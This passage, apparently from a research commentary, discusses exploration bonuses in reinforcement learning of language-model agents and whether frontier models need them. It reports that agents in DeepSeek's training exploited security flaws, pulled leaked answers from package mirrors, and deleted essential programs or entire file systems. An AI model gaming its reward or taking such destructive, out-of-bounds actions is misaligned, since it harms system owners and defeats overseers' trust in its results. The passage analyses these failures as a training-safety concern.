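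Larger agents also have more ways to exploit a bonus. During DeepSeek's training, agents used recently disclosed security flaws and obtained leaked answers through package mirror services. Some deleted essential programs or the entire file system. A damaged system produces many error messages that the agent has never seen, so a simple bonus for unfamiliar states would reward the damage. DeepSeek counts a crash as a failed rollout, but a bonus given even to failed rollouts could still encourage crashes. Small models in a text-based household simulation have no comparable opportunities, so success there doesn't show that a bonus would be safe in a realistic environment.

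It is also unclear how much frontier models need these bonuses, which are meant to keep a model's solutions from becoming less varied during training. This narrowing appears in models that train repeatedly on a few thousand problems of one kind. Training on millions of varied tasks might slow it, because the model has less chance to settle on one solution to each task, or might spread it across tasks, because they all share the same weights. Answering this would require two large training runs that differ only in the bonus, with pass@k measured before and after distillation.
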